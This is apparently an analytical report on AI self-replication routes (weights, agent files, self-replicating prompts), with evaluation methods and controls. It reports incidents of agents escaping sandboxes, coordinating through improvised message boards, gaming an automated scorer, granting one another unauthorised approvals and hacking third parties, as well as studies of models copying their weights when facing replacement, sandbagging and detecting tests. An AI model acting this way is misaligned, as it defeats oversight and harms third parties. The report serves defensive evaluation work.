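Researchers later tried to move personas like the "awakened" ones of 2025 between models by fine-tuning. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases. She guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

Lopez distinguishes two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out this sort of persona in anyone's chatbot, and users posted seeds for strangers to try. A "spore" is a fuller record of one persona, which its owner can use to revive that persona in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time.

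Each time the text spread, a person had to copy it from one window to another. The chatbot might suggest posting and write the post, and by the summer of 2025 some accounts published almost nothing written by a human. The person copying the text didn't necessarily read it. In one exchange between two personas, the messages switched to an encoding that people can't read at sight, and Lopez thinks the users probably no longer knew what they were passing on.

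The number of cases doesn't show how readily the seeds spread, because a persona can also appear without one. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. One of her reasons is that users were upset to find that other people had "their" insights. Claude models had drifted towards similar spiritual themes, and a commenter pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4's training data probably ended before the first GPT-4o examples. But in the few full conversations Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed.

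The reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes, depends on how many personas appeared on their own and how many came from seeds that earlier users had posted. Once an outbreak is over, it equals the share of cases that came from an earlier one. If 30 of 100 personas came from seeds, the reproduction number was 0.3, and the seeds would have died out without the spontaneous cases. If 95 came from seeds, it was 0.95, and a slightly more effective seed could have kept spreading on its own. Lopez does not report how many of her 115 cases came from seeds.

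The timing suggests that GPT-4o mattered a great deal. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, then a sharp rise at the start of April, days after OpenAI updated the model. Cases fell off in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. One commenter reported reviving the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason at length before answering drifted back to normal. This is only one user's recollection, but it is a reason not to assume that such prompts work on only one model.

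Lopez calls the harmful cases parasitic, but several commenters objected that the users were willing and supplied most of the motivation themselves. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. Another commenter had already given the most useful answer, that nobody can predict how far a prompt will spread without knowing why people choose to post it. Each copying step requires a person, so the copying rate depends partly on how willing people are to post the prompt.

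### OpenClaw agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that attracted many OpenClaw users in early 2026, could in principle allow self-replicating prompts to spread without human involvement. An OpenClaw agent on the site can read strangers' text and act on it while its owner is away. AgentWorm spread between OpenClaw agents in the laboratory under broadly similar conditions.

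But it was hard to tell which posts were the agents' own. An owner can dictate a post, or give the agent a character that makes a certain kind of post likely, and readers can't easily tell the result from a post the agent came up with itself. A commenter on Lopez's post noticed a Moltbook agent arguing that agents needed encrypted platforms where nobody could watch them talk. The agent signed its messages with the alchemical symbol for fire, which was common among the personas of 2025.

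The agent might have picked up the symbol from another agent, which would be text spreading without human help. Its owner might equally have given it a persona from the year before, the model might have produced the symbol unprompted, or a person might have written the post. An investigator would need to see what the agent had read and stored beforehand to tell which happened, and the post includes none of that.

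Moltbook is better evidence about contact between agents, which the laboratory studies mostly had to assume. The site shows that owners will readily connect their agents to a public forum, so contact with strangers also happens outside experiments.

### The Hugging Face incident

Investigators had the agents' logs for an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Instead, the agents left messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, got onto the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

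An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

According to the summary in OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. The summary doesn't list model weights, and OpenAI's blog post doesn't report any copying of weights either. The agents ran commands remotely on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, while their own model stayed at OpenAI.

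The way the attack ended fits this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated the incident independently for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and activity dropped. They couldn't establish why the agents stopped. A copy running independently on Hugging Face's machines would have had no reason to stop at the same time.

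Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't "swarm and escape" their test environments. That is a fair summary if "escape" means that an agent's actions reach the outside world, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the model itself had moved.

On July 19, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, in activity separate from the Hugging Face attack. Within days, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and related models. It later moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing their keys. These precautions are sensible after a break-in and don't show that any agent had tried to take the weights.

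The agents' motives also had little to do with survival. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing, which weakens this evidence against self-preservation.

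### What the agents passed to one another

The incident is much more informative about the spread of text than about weight exfiltration. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The investigators could trace some habits from one agent to another. On July 9, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created a similar folder, apparently without having seen the first. A third folder appeared about eight hours after that, and within seven minutes another agent had inspected it and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

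The last step is a clear case of copying with no human involved. The earlier steps show how separate invention can be mistaken for copying, because two agents running on the same model can invent the same thing independently. Without the logs, the second mailbox would have looked like a copy of the first.

Text could also outlast the agents that wrote it. On July 13, agents worried about impersonation began signing their messages cryptographically, and a later group that rediscovered the message board adopted the practice. But these agents adopted the conventions because they found them useful, not because a message told them to copy it, as a self-replicating prompt would.

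The spread of a goal between agents is harder to trace than the spread of a message between mailboxes. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. That figure may overstate how many caught the goal from other agents. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, and they had similar exercises and were all trying to understand the scorer, so many might have joined after simply learning that the attack was possible.

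Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined at the busiest time. Agents could have more than one reason. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators say they didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but shared motives seem to explain more of the spread than orders do.

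Messages changed what some agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes one agent that had stopped because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to approve this, posted an approval with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Other agents read the board, decided that the activity was wrong and left.

Deleting the text didn't end the behaviour. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the package store in early July, and agents had set up new ones by July 8. According to OpenAI, the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Removing every copy would end an outbreak caused only by a self-replicating prompt, but these models had learned to restart the behaviour without a copy.

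### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September. All four happened during hacking exercises. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
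- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into third-party systems and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic says that each run involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents and never pursued anything beyond its exercise. Its incident summaries don't mention any transfer of weights. The PyPI case comes closest to propagation because one upload reached 15 systems, but those systems got the package from a central repository. To spread like a worm, the package would have had to pass from some of those systems to others, which Anthropic's summary doesn't describe.

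Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that intrusions of this kind were rare at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about self-replicating prompts. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, and a message passed between agents inside one internal system might not leave any.

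These incidents, like OpenAI's, probably overstate what the same models do in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. This finding offers little reassurance about open-weight models, because their users choose the harness.

### Why spread might go unseen

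Self-replicating text is hard to spot because each copy looks like ordinary content. An internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who led the response to an early July outage didn't know the board existed. On the board that Wijk and colleagues studied, messages and pieces of files made up about 1.2 million of some 20 million entries. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning and used about $400,000 in computing credit over six days, yet they still expected to have missed errors in their analysis. Outside observers of Moltbook don't have comparable access or resources.

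A search of public reports can miss a good deal. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to August 5, 2026 and found no public case of the full scenario, in which a hidden instruction reaches many agents, lies dormant and later sets off coordinated destruction. A prompt that only copied itself between a few hundred assistants would not have met this definition.

Weights are easier to notice because they are large. One of the private files that OpenAI's agents took was 731 megabytes. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade study is about 160 times as big, and a terabyte of weights would be nearly 1,400 times as big.

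A company that notices a transfer that large may not tell the public, because it has commercial and perhaps security reasons to keep a theft of its weights quiet. Anthropic published its January incident about eight months after it happened, because it had not found it sooner. With open weights, there may be no theft to discover. A small open-weight model spreading across poorly monitored machines could be the hardest case to detect, since no developer would hold the logs.

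### Isolation that someone has checked

Anthropic's four incidents happened in an environment that lacked the isolation everyone relied on, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all of them. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before each run would probably have exposed the mistake. OpenAI had the same problem in an exercise run by Irregular, a security testing company. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026), a model attacked a real website that happened to share its fictional target's name. Irregular had also hosted the misconfigured environment in Anthropic's case, so relying on the same contractor exposed both developers to the same kind of failure.

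OpenAI's sandboxes might well have passed that simple check, because they had no direct connection to the internet. The agents got out through a shared service that had one. After the outage in early July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. A useful check therefore has to cover every service the sandbox can reach, and someone has to try to break out again after each repair.

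Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and that the model took unauthorised actions online. When a test needs internet access, researchers have to restrict which systems the model can reach and what it can do there.

Replication tests also need isolation between runs, or the results will be wrong. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of copying itself unaided and a 50 percent chance if it finds notes from a successful run. Ten isolated runs would produce one success on average. If the first success leaves notes that every later run can read, the average rises to about 2.4, and the researchers would report a rate of 24 percent instead of 10. They could test the isolation by leaving a harmless, unique file in one run and confirming that no other run can find it.

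Telling a model that it is in a simulation is no substitute for any of this. Claude Mythos 5 kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that they were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers running a replication test can rely on the model to hold back even less, because they have asked it to spread.

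The break-ins of 2026 could end when the runs ended or when the victims cut off access, but a working replicator that escaped through the same kind of gap could continue after its test ended. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post by the security company Sophos, quotes Anthropic's view that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system a model runs in. That standard may be too low for replication tests, since many of those other systems are connected to the internet.

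## Capability evaluations: what is measured now and what each route requires

Published evaluations of AI replication mostly measure whether a model can complete the steps needed to copy itself to another machine. This is a sensible measure for weight exfiltration, but it reveals little about self-replicating prompts, because almost any assistant can copy text. The important measure for prompts is how often assistants that receive a hostile message follow its instructions. Companies and regulators have mostly written their thresholds for other dangers.

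### From 5 percent to 60 percent

The main official figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on simplified replication tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

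The tasks come from RepliBench, the institute's tests of the skills needed for replication. Air and colleagues describe it as 20 families of tasks in four domains: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a model on new hardware, and continuing to run there. Tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The 5 and 60 percent figures cover 11 of the 20 families. The institute normally ran each task ten times per model. It doesn't name the models, and it withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

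An average of 60 percent across separate tasks can overstate a model's chance of replicating, because a real replicator would have to complete all of them in sequence. Suppose replication takes four steps and a model succeeds at each 60 percent of the time. It would complete all four in 0.6^4, or about 13 percent, of attempts. If its success rates were 90, 80, 40 and 30 percent, the average would still be 60 percent, but it would complete all four in only about 9 percent of attempts.

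The second pattern is closer to what the institute found. In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. An agent could improve its chances by retrying the steps it failed, but it would also have to avoid detection throughout, which the tasks don't fully reproduce. The institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

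That conclusion is now a year old, and the weak steps have probably improved the most since. In the Palisade study, the step that improved most from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 was copying the weights, but this evidence covers only that step, in one model family and on one easy target. Nobody has tested nearly as thoroughly whether a model can stay on a machine, since Palisade stopped its longest chain once the last copy was running.

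Air and colleagues also quote an earlier RepliBench result, which is easy to confuse with the 60 percent figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, but the measure was "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 6.7 percent of its attempts has a pass@10 of 50 percent (1 − 0.933^10). Pass@10 suits steps that an agent can retry freely, such as installing software, but it overstates the agent's ability on steps that allow only one attempt, such as an identity check that closes the account after a failure.

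The 60 percent average is also imprecise because it covers only 11 tasks. The institute calculates its error bars from how much success rates vary between tasks. If a model nearly always solved some tasks and almost never solved others, the standard deviation might be about 0.4, and the standard error would be 0.4 ÷ √11, or about 12 percentage points. A score of 60 percent would then be hard to distinguish from 50 or 70 percent. The rise from below 5 percent is far too large for this imprecision to explain.

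A low score may partly reflect how hard the testers tried. The institute thinks it may generally underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always build a harness for the task. In its hacking tests, two weeks of work on the harness and prompts raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. Reviewing its first year of testing under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

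### Why two developers dropped their thresholds

While the scores were rising, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave replication a smaller part in deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards.

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a capability METR defined that year. A model that reached it would automatically have needed stricter protection. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which only prompted more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but had since decided that replication, at the levels it first considered, didn't require the next tier of protection. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped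 replication from the capability thresholds.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that can automate research and development. The policy still covers theft of weights, but mainly because of what a thief could do with the model. Anthropic also still studies replication, including in its October 2026 experiments with cheap devices.

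OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a "Research Category", alongside capabilities such as long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance on tests. The *Preparedness Framework* defines Research Categories as capabilities that could pose a risk of severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for a "Tracked Category". OpenAI is still working out the threats they pose and how to test for them. Air and colleagues point out that replication was previously in a tracked category, and that the change means a model's ability to replicate no longer holds up its release.

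In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected to how OpenAI's framework treats autonomous replication. As he reads it, replication isn't worrying enough under the framework unless someone can name a particular harm that comes with it. He thinks defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is hopeless, especially for replication.

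The companies have a reasonable case, since GLM-5.2's results suggest that the ability to replicate is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. But Mowshowitz's objection is also reasonable, because a company can't retrain or switch off a copy running somewhere else. Even if replication itself adds little harm, it makes other misjudgements about the model harder to correct.

Other thresholds still cover parts of the weight-exfiltration route. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the critical level for hacking (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model that good at hacking would attract attention even without a replication test, but one that was mediocre at hacking and very good at installing itself might go unnoticed.

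OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, comes closer. Its highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it, which is close to what METR calls rogue replication. However, OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

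### Official lists

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists self-replication both as a capability developers should consider when identifying risks and as a possible cause of losing control of a model. OpenAI's definition of loss of control follows much of the code's wording but leaves out self-replication. Each company draws up its own risk tiers and has to justify them. The code doesn't set a score at which a developer has to act.

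The code defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model or by an unauthorised person. Including theft by people is useful for testing, because a copy stolen by a person can spread just as well as one the model took itself.

The code addresses text that spreads between assistants less directly. It lists interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk, and its signatories accept that they should consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software into which others may build their models. A developer could reasonably take this to include testing its model inside an email assistant. But the chapter applies to model providers, not to companies that build assistants with the models, and its chairs assumed when drafting it that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. Many systems that could receive a hostile message would be outside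 it.

The clearest official recognition of the text route is in ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains it. The ATLAS entry *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* covers self-replicating prompts, which attackers usually combine with other instructions, for example to leak data.

PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, lists the technique under persistence (ways for an attacker to keep a foothold) and rates it "demonstrated", with Morris II as the only case study. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced these ratings in September 2025 to record how much evidence shows that a technique works. "Demonstrated" ranks above "feasible", which covers techniques that have worked only in research or academic settings. The higher rating seems generous because Morris II is an academic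 worm tested in a simulated email system, but the experiments on OpenClaw now support it better.

ATLAS describes prompt copying as an attack on a system, while the companies' frameworks describe weight copying as a capability a model might have. Both descriptions are accurate, but they can lead to different work. A capability threshold requires someone to measure the capability and decide whether it is too high. A catalogue entry informs security teams that an attack exists, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often the attack works on a particular model or decide how low that rate needs to be.

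### What the weight route requires

Whether a model can spread by copying weights depends on the capabilities of the model doing the copying and on the security of the weights. Developers need to test these separately, because a weak model can still spread if a person steals its weights and does the difficult parts.

When weights are guarded, evaluations need to test the storage. Testers, and the model itself, can try to reach a harmless stand-in file protected in the same way as the real weights. One test before release isn't enough, because the result will change when the company reorganises its servers, even if the model stays the same.

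An open-weight model has no such protection, so the risk depends on what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals, so developers should also test a version that doesn't refuse before publishing the weights. They also have to allow for others finding better ways to use the model. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is especially wise for open weights.

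Tests of separate skills show which step holds a model back, but only a test of the whole process shows whether the skills work together. Palisade's milestones provide both kinds of information. The most demanding measure is whether the new copy makes another. In the Palisade runs where each agent had to start the next agent itself, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded once in 16 attempts. Air and colleagues report this as 6 percent, but one success in 16 is consistent with any true rate from about 0.2 to 30 percent.

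Almost no published evaluations test agents against defended machines. Air and colleagues list common defences that their targets lacked, such as rate limits and intrusion detection. Adding these one at a time would show which ones stop an agent. It would also let researchers compare scores across model generations, which they can't do with the current easy targets.

### Testing a model as a host

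An evaluation for the text route has to start with the system that receives the message. A person or a model can write the hostile message, so showing that a new model can't write one offers little protection. Whether the message succeeds depends on the model that reads it, the harness around that model, and what the owner has allowed the assistant to do. A developer should therefore test its model as a host by giving it hostile text during ordinary work and recording how often it passes the text on.

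A model's general capability doesn't determine how good a host it is for self-replicating prompts. In the institute's analysis of attacks from a public competition on AI agent security, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the differences in how well models resisted. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much work companies put into defences. The attacks covered many kinds of harmful request and weren't about self-replication, but the result is still a reason for caution about the suggestion by Papadopoulos and colleagues that more capable models may resist harmful ideas better.

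A test for self-replicating prompts also has to record whether an agent passes the prompt on. Evaluations of prompt injection usually record whether the model carried out the attacker's task, so they would miss the AgentWorm agents that refused the task but still passed the prompt on. If a developer trained a model only to refuse harmful tasks, the prompt could still spread through agents that appeared safe.

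The harness also matters, as AgentWorm's lower success rate on Hermes Agent showed. Model developers and harness makers can't test every combination of model and harness that owners put together, so they will have to start with the common ones.

Testing one system at a time leaves out the second hop, where the ideas in *Mind Viruses* usually failed. A full test gives a second agent the copy the first agent wrote, including any changes, and records whether the second agent passes it on. At least some of these tests should pair different models.

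### Tests for agent-file replication

For agents that copy only their own files, eggsyntax proposes five measurements, all on a frontier model with a harness such as OpenClaw or Claude Code:

- whether the agent can build a hosting service that would be hard to shut down
- whether, if such a service already exists, it can open an account, pay for it and get itself running there
- whether it can then stay running and active for about a week
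- how often it is inclined to do these things, across a range of personalities
- whether it can, or tends to, make more copies after the first

eggsyntax separates the first two because a person might build the hosting service for profit, in which case an agent would only have to become a customer. This is the right division. The second test is much easier to pass, and most replicators would face only that one.

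RepliBench already covers some of this. eggsyntax notes that it measures skills such as obtaining resources separately from copying weights, so those results are useful for agent files as well. They are also less reassuring than the other results, because money and computing power are much of what agent-file replication needs, and the models of 2025 were best at the simplified tasks for obtaining them. The week-long test complements RepliBench well because keeping access was one of those models' weak points.

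Testing the model alone wouldn't be enough. As of March 2026, eggsyntax knew of no good analysis comparing these agents' reliability with that of the models inside them. In one early audit of 34 test cases, OpenClaw failed mostly on vague requests, open-ended goals and harmful requests that looked innocent. Tests of an agent's tendencies should therefore include vague and open-ended instructions, which many owners also give their agents.

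The range of personalities matters because an average across them could be misleading. If 99 personalities never copy themselves and one always does, the average rate is 1 percent, but the one that copies itself would become common.

### Replication without a request

Nearly all these tests measure capability. Propensity, or how often a model does something unasked, is harder to measure. The institute's trends report defines self-replication as a model making copies of itself without an explicit prompt, but the 60 percent figure comes from tasks that models were trying to complete. The institute says only that there is no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts.

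Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by B. Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a server cluster and were under operational strain. They also cite 2024 work by Meinke and others in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

These results don't contradict the institute's. Propensity is how often a model does something in a particular situation, and a model that never copies itself during routine coding may do so when it faces replacement. The absence of attempts is evidence of low propensity only if the model had an opportunity to copy itself. If a test environment contains no weights and no second machine, a model inclined to copy itself will look the same as one that isn't.

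A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The automated search could only find what the models wrote down. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will meet its own safety recommendations, partly because AI is increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

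Suppose a model tries to replicate in 2 percent of situations that it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true one. Forty-seven runs would probably show no attempts, while three thousand would show about six, which would at least reveal the problem. If the model recognises every test, researchers will see no attempts however many runs they do.

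Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated, and a model that thinks nothing is at stake may be more willing to copy itself in a test than in real use. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers can't correct for it simply by adjusting the rate upwards. They can vary how realistic the test is and see whether the behaviour changes, or look for attempts in records of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to expect a test.

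Capability results are less affected, because the model is directly asked to do its best. But the institute found that models can underperform subtly when told to, and that its methods for detecting this were less accurate for a larger model doing a complex task with tools than for small models.

For self-replicating prompts, the useful measure is how often a model follows the instructions in a message it receives. This measure can also be distorted, because a model that recognizes a planted email as a test may refuse an instruction it would follow in a real inbox.

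### What no successes can rule out

In the Palisade study, GPT-5 produced no working copy in 47 runs, not counting three that it refused. A model with a low success rate would often produce the same result, so these runs don't show that GPT-5 couldn't do the task.

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing 47 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^47. That chance is 62 percent if the success rate is 1 percent, 9 percent if it is 5 percent, and 5 percent if it is 6.2 percent. Researchers conventionally treat a possibility as ruled out at the 5 percent level, so the 47 failed runs rule out success rates above about 6 percent but not lower ones.

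A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of runs. The table gives exact values.

| Runs without a success | Highest rate still possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | One RepliBench task in the trends report |
| 47 | 6.2% | GPT-5 in the Palisade study |
| 85 | 3.5% | GPT-5.1 in the Palisade study |
| 300 | 1.0% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

The limits apply only to the model, prompt, harness and target tested, and don't predict how the next version will perform. GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in 12 of 36 runs.

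Three thousand runs may be affordable. A replication in the Palisade study took 30 to 60 minutes, so 3,000 runs would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours of machine time. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1–2 an hour for the single GPU that their smaller Qwen models used, so the total would be $1,500 to $6,000. Testing a commercial model would cost more, because the testers would also have to pay for its output. Trials of a hostile message can be much shorter, and Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 of them.

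The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If agents can read notes from earlier runs, or if the same fault in the harness makes every run fail, 3,000 runs may provide little more information than a few. The EU code lists large enough samples and repeated tests under different conditions as signs of a valid evaluation, but it doesn't define "large enough". The sample size needed depends on how low a rate would still be dangerous, which differs between the two routes.

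### Why low rates matter more for text

At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the weight route would barely work. A copy would need about 1,000 suitable targets to produce one new copy on average. Trying them one after another, at 45 minutes each, would take about a month, and each attempt would risk detection. Attempts that fail early would take less time, and a copy might be able to attack several machines at once, but it would still have to find the machines.

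Suppose each affected agent posts a self-replicating prompt to a forum where 2,000 other agents read it, and 0.1 percent of them pass it on in the same way. Each affected agent then leads to an average of two more, so the reproduction number is two and the prompt spreads.

This gives a rule for how many trials it takes to test a host. If each affected agent reaches *N* others, the copying rate has to be below 1/*N* to keep the reproduction number below one. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 3*N* trials with no copies. That means 60 trials for an email assistant that writes to 20 other assistants, and 3,000 for an agent that posts where 1,000 others read. If the 47 runs that GPT-5 failed were treated as a test of a host, they would be enough only for agents with fewer than about 16 readers.

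An outbreak can be large even if the reproduction number is below one. An attacker who emails a million assistants will affect 1,000 of them if 0.1 percent copy the message. If each affected assistant affects 0.5 others on average, the total is 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 2,000. Sending another million emails costs the attacker very little, whereas a model that copies its own weights needs another set of machines with the right hardware for each copy.

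An average copying rate can also hide a rare text that spreads well. If one hostile text in 1,000 works on nearly every agent and the others never work, a test that picks texts at random will measure a copying rate of 0.1 percent. An attacker who finds the one that works will get a rate close to 100 percent, and if the agents all run on the same model, every owner will face that rate. Testing one text 3,000 times gives a good estimate of its copying rate but doesn't rule out a text that spreads better. Developers therefore need to search deliberately for texts that work, as OpenAI's automated attacker does, and then run enough trials to measure how well the best of them spread.

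### A set of tests

Evaluators can already run most of these tests on isolated networks with harmless tasks. "Success" in the table means that the system showed the behavior being tested, which is usually a result its developer does not want.

| Route | What to test | On which system | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Getting guarded weights out | The developer's storage, with a harmless stand-in file | A tester or the model obtains the whole file |
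| Weight | Copying to a machine that is already open | The acting model and its harness; for open weights, also a version without refusals | The new copy answers requests without help from the original |
| Weight | The whole process, including the break-in | The same, against targets with ordinary defences | The new copy makes another working copy |
| Weight | Propensity | The model in realistic work, with weights and a second machine within reach | Any attempt to copy itself that nobody asked for, even if it fails |
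| Agent files | Setting up and staying active | An agent with its harness, on several models | The copy pays its way and is still active after a week |
| Agent files | Propensity to spread | The same agent with many different personalities | It makes further copies without a request |
| Text | Copying by one host | Each common combination of model, harness and permissions | The text reaches a place where another agent will read it, whether or not the host did any harm |
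| Text | The second hop | A pair or group of agents on different models | An agent passes on the copy that another agent wrote |
| Text | Propensity to start an outbreak | The acting model in realistic work with other agents | It writes self-replicating instructions that nobody asked for |

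## Controls: which limit one route, which limit both

Guarding a model's weights does almost nothing to stop a self-replicating prompt, and most defences against hostile text don't prevent a model from copying itself when its operator has told it to. A smaller group of controls, such as narrow permissions, works against both routes because it limits what a program can reach, whatever the program's purpose. Publishing a model's weights removes one set of controls entirely and weakens several others.

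### Restricting access to weights

The most direct protection is to let fewer people and programs access the files. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for protecting them in 2024. As Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. A developer at level 5 can plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

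The scale describes human attackers. A model that tried to take its own weights would be closer to an insider, because its developer has already given it access to some internal systems. OpenAI's decision to move its research model's weights to restricted storage after the break-in of July 2026 was a control on this kind of insider access.

However, access can't fall to zero, because every server that answers customers has to load the weights. The next two controls therefore deal with what can leave those servers.

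### Limiting outgoing data

A developer can cap how much data a server sends at roughly what its customers need. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a terabyte of weights takes 100 days to move, compared with 2.2 hours over an unrestricted gigabit connection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calls this one of the most straightforward and effective defences and credits the proposal to Ryan Greenblatt, who also suggested compressing the model's answers so that the cap could be lower.

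A large provider can't set such a low cap for its whole service, since its data centres may exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with users. Images, voice and video make a low cap even harder to set because they need far more outgoing data than text. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output, so that the model servers only need to send text. They also note that an inference server does one predictable job, which makes strange traffic easier to spot than on an ordinary company network, although the server's load varies a lot.

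Research on compression weakens the protection that file size gives, because a smaller file takes less time to move.

### Checking that answers came from the model

Even with a cap, someone who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this by regenerating some of the answers.

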